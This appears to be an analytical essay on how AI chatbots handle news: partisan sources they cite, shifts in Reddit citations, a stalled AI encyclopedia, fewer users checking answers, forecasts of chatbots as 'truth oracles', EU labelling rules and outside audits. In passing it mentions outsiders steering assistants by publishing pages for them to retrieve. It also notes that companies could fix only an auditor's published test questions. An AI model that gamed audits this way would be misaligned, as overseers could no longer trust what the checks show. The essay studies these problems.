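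Outsiders can influence an assistant by publishing pages for it to find. Chatbots' sources have included Russian state outlets and American political groups. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two analysts at NewsGuard, who tested seven chatbots before the midterm elections. They asked about candidates and issues covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites made to look like independent local newspapers. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers. In 7.7% of all the answers, these sites were the only sources cited in the text itself. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

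ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The 168 answers came from seven chatbots, presumably 24 from each, which is so few that ChatGPT's true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 85%. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more.

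The 48.2% figure doesn't show how often a voter would encounter such a site, since the analysts chose subjects that the sites had covered. For a little-known candidate, a partisan site may have published one of the few articles available, and an ordinary search engine might list it too. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so the company benefits from public concern about unreliable ones. But the finding that the chatbots almost never disclosed a source's politics doesn't depend much on how the analysts chose the questions.

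Sources can also change without anyone trying to deceive the public. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes a fall in how often ChatGPT cited Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. From 18 July to 7 August 2026, Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. By the middle of the month it averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the reason for certain.

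A similar drop in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%, cut Reddit's share price by more than 10%. Analysts spent weeks looking for the cause of the drop. Many suspected a change at Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools collect 100 search results at once, but the analytics company Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole drop. OpenAI may also have decided to rely less on Reddit.

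Chatbots can also keep citing a source after it has gone out of date. Klonick and DiResta found that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appeared not to have updated a single article since 24 April 2026. It had once decided on a typical suggested correction in about three minutes, but by August more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and an analysis of over 34,000 pages found no decisions for more than three months. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia an estimated 356,000 times. Someone who asked ChatGPT a question might read an old error from Grokipedia without knowing that the site had stopped making corrections.

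In each case, people outside the AI companies noticed the problem, and they usually had a reason to look. The August figures for Reddit came from Promptwatch, a company that studies how websites get into AI answers, and Reddit's investors had money at stake. A small newspaper that disappeared from ChatGPT's citations would have no analysts working on its behalf, and its staff might not find out for months.

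Owners of the older press also had political interests, and some influenced coverage for decades. An assistant is in one way easier to examine than a newspaper, because anyone can ask it hundreds of questions and compare the answers. Klonick and DiResta accept that newspapers and libraries were never neutral, but argue that people could at least see which institution had made a choice. Some AI sources will be impossible to examine. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. Google said the records would help improve its products and AI models. If the sale goes through, reporters and historians may be unable to check what a model has learned from them.

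### Fewer people who check

Even an AI system that nobody has captured makes mistakes, and someone has to find them. The worry is that people will forget how to check a claim, or stop bothering. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that followed people for a month had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI weakened their judgment. Some evidence from education supports the worry, though from a different task. Taddicken and colleagues describe two case studies in Israel of students using AI on design projects. The students felt more capable, but many wrote few prompts and accepted the output uncritically, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

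People may check AI answers less often as the answers become more accurate. Someone who checks 20 answers a week finds about one mistake a week if 5% of the answers are wrong. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the same number of checks turns up about one mistake every ten weeks, and most people would stop checking. Each of them may be right to stop, but the remaining errors would then go uncorrected for longer, and they would be harder to recognize because readers would no longer expect them.

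The people who rely on AI most may also be the least prepared to check it. In an American survey that Taddicken and colleagues describe, people who felt emotionally attached to AI trusted it more and relied on it more for information, especially if they knew little about how it works. The survey could not show whether the attachment caused the trust, but the finding is a reason to doubt that experience alone will protect users.

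The public can catch errors in the news even if few readers check it. If 100,000 people read the same false sentence and one in a thousand looks it up, 100 people will find the error. Some readers will already know the truth because they were there. Newspapers have always relied on a few such people to report mistakes to the editor, who then prints a correction where other readers can see it.

AI answers make it harder for readers who spot an error to alert others. An assistant may word its answer differently for each person, and no one else sees it. If a resident of Ksar el-Kebir notices that a chatbot has given the wrong number of people who fled the floods, they can correct it in their own chat, but no one else will know. A small number of careful readers can protect the public only if they have somewhere to report an error and the company both fixes it and makes the correction visible.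 Losing a text that everyone can see could therefore do more damage than losing the skill of checking, since most people never checked much of what they read.

### What assistants could improve

Optimists compare AI with the ways people would otherwise get their information. Many people skip the news, see it only in passing on social media, or hear a rumor and never look it up. An assistant can answer their questions in plain language at any hour and keep responding for as long as they want to argue. Conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used web search. A few accurate systems could therefore spread corrections as widely as errors spread through inaccurate ones.

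AI could also make political news less hostile. Browser summaries are often less angry than the articles they shorten, and an agreeable chatbot from the other party can make people feel warmer toward that party for a while. But less anger isn't always better. A report that officials ignored warnings before a disaster should probably make readers angry, and readers who feel nothing may not demand a fix.

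Taddicken and colleagues argue that AI can make complicated subjects easier to understand by translating, summarizing and explaining them. This could matter most for people who find the news hard to follow or don't read the language it was written in. In Karell and colleagues' experiments, people at every level of education learned more from ChatGPT's historical texts than from Wikipedia's, so the benefits of easier wording don't seem limited to people who are already well informed.

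So far, the people most likely to use chatbots for news are those who already follow it closely. Even a tool that helps all its users can widen the gap between well-informed people and everyone else if most of its users are already well informed. Taddicken and colleagues also describe research on patients in China, which found that AI could strengthen some patients' position with their doctors while putting others at a disadvantage, reinforcing existing inequalities.

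A fluent translation can also make it harder to see where an account came from, because the reader sees no foreign text. United Nations University notes that most language models learn mainly from North American and European perspectives. A person in Africa or Latin America could ask about their own country's economy and get an outsider's account in their own language. When Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots in Hindi, the systems often relied on English-language pages.

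### Narayanan's forecast

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, expects assistants to improve enough that many people will treat them as a "truth oracle". He said this in a keynote to journalists and researchers at Northwestern University. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* that Narayanan put the wider change about ten years away, and cites a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already used chatbots this way.

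Current chatbots combine a language model with tools that search the web, open documents and run code, so Narayanan argues that the usual picture of them as next-word predictors is out of date. Once-famous errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" or suggesting glue on pizza, have become rare. He thinks companies are gradually fixing the rest and that people's expectations will then catch up. He says his young children may never experience made-up answers from AI the way adults have, and compares the change to Wikipedia's rise from a distrusted website to a widely accepted reference.

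Arvind Narayanan predicts that "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, will go to chatbots. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, he sees a newspaper as a bundle of jobs, including reporting, analysis and fact-checking, that ended up together for historical and economic reasons. Specialist outlets, charities and independent writers have already taken over some of these jobs. If chatbots take the simple facts, journalists will be left mainly with disputed questions and storytelling, and he thinks they should be more open about their perspective.

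Narayanan said that the change wasn't inevitable and that he wasn't calling it a good thing. He also admitted that he had never worked in a newsroom and might not know what he was talking about. He calls the imbalance of power between AI companies and publishers the "real crisis". A publisher needs to appear in chatbots more than an AI company needs any one publisher, so the company can pay less than the journalism is worth. He suggested giving journalists a say in how AI companies design their algorithms, somewhat like Meta's Oversight Board, and building a political coalition that might support a tax on AI and social media companies.

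His forecast about accuracy is plausible, given how much AI systems have improved on news questions since 2022. But engineers can fix the mistakes he mentioned, whereas many errors about the news occur because the system can't find a good report. Better models won't help if nobody has written one. Even a list of local candidates depends on an election office or a reporter publishing it, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit often took information about candidates from partisan sites.

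The comparison with Wikipedia also leaves out Wikipedia's openness. Wikipedia became more trusted while anyone could read its edit history and see what its editors disagreed about. Klonick and DiResta argue that this openness lets people contest its errors and biases. A chatbot could become as accurate and as trusted as Wikipedia without being open in this way. People would then be right to believe most of its answers, but would have few ways to notice if it got worse.

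### Official anchors and AI labels

At the United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU asked countries to recognize public service media as a "trust anchor" in their national rules on AI, Advanced Television reports. Luis Jiménez, who works for the EBU's news service, said that AI companies were making bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. Among campaigners at the event, the 5Rights Foundation wanted developers to prove that AI systems affecting children are safe, accurate and effective before they go on sale, while Fondation Abeona and the Global Trust Challenge asked for open technical standards that no company could dictate.

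Recognition alone wouldn't change what a chatbot retrieves. In the Icelandic study, a model mostly cited other sites even when researchers asked it to prefer a list of trusted ones. Some broadcasters would also have to let AI companies use their work, which the BBC restricts. A rule that made chatbots rely on one broadcaster would bring back the problem of shared error, because that broadcaster's mistakes would reach everyone. Where the government controls public broadcasting, the same rule could make every assistant repeat official propaganda. The EBU's members would gain from such a rule, so governments should look for independent evidence that it works before adopting it.

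Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public, according to Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). The rule doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI. Publishers don't have to disclose AI text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act also exempts uses that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

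The main exception makes sense if readers mostly need to know whether anyone takes responsibility for the wording. A label would warn them about text that nobody had reviewed, but it would tell them little if it appeared on every article that AI had helped to edit. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether an editor checked the article carefully, glanced at it, or ignored the law. Experiments also give little reason to expect labels to have large effects. In Prajod and colleagues' small study, a one-line disclosure made no noticeable difference to trust.

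The rule may also not cover the products that rewrite the most news, because it applies to published text, and a chatbot's private answer to one person doesn't obviously count as published. Another part of Article 50 requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, but ChatGPT's users already know that. They would learn more from being told the source of each claim, but the disclosure rule doesn't require that.

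### Outside audits and public services

Outside audits have the best record of finding problems, since people outside the companies found the changes in Reddit's citations, the frozen encyclopedia and the partisan election sources. Some checks would be easy to automate. In a sample of 1,000 ChatGPT citations, the number linking to Reddit would have dropped from about 38 to 5 in August 2026, too large a drop to mistake for chance. An auditor who ran the same few hundred questions every day could track citations this way for many outlets. Checking what an answer leaves out, or whether it favors one side, is harder to automate because people have to read the answer and judge it.

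There is less evidence that audits make products better. The BBC found fewer problems in its second round of testing, but the companies were also releasing new models, so the criticism may not have caused the improvement. Auditors who publish their exact questions make it easy for a company to fix only those answers. They could avoid this by keeping some questions secret and changing them often.

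Outsiders can only guess why an answer changed, as the search for the cause of Reddit's decline showed. AI companies could publish a monthly count of the sites they cite and a notice when they change how retrieval works. Klonick and DiResta's examples suggest that such notices would help publishers and researchers even if ordinary users never read them. Full details might also help propagandists and marketers get their pages cited, which is a reasonable argument for giving some of the data only to approved auditors.

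Public or curated services go further by controlling the sources. The best evidence comes from Iceland, where the university's old archive gave a model safer sources than the open web but left most questions unanswered. The quality of a curated archive, like that of Grokipedia, depends on the people or systems that keep it up to date. A news service would need editors to add reports every day, which costs far more than setting up the chatbot, and it would have to attract people who can get a quick answer from a commercial assistant for free.
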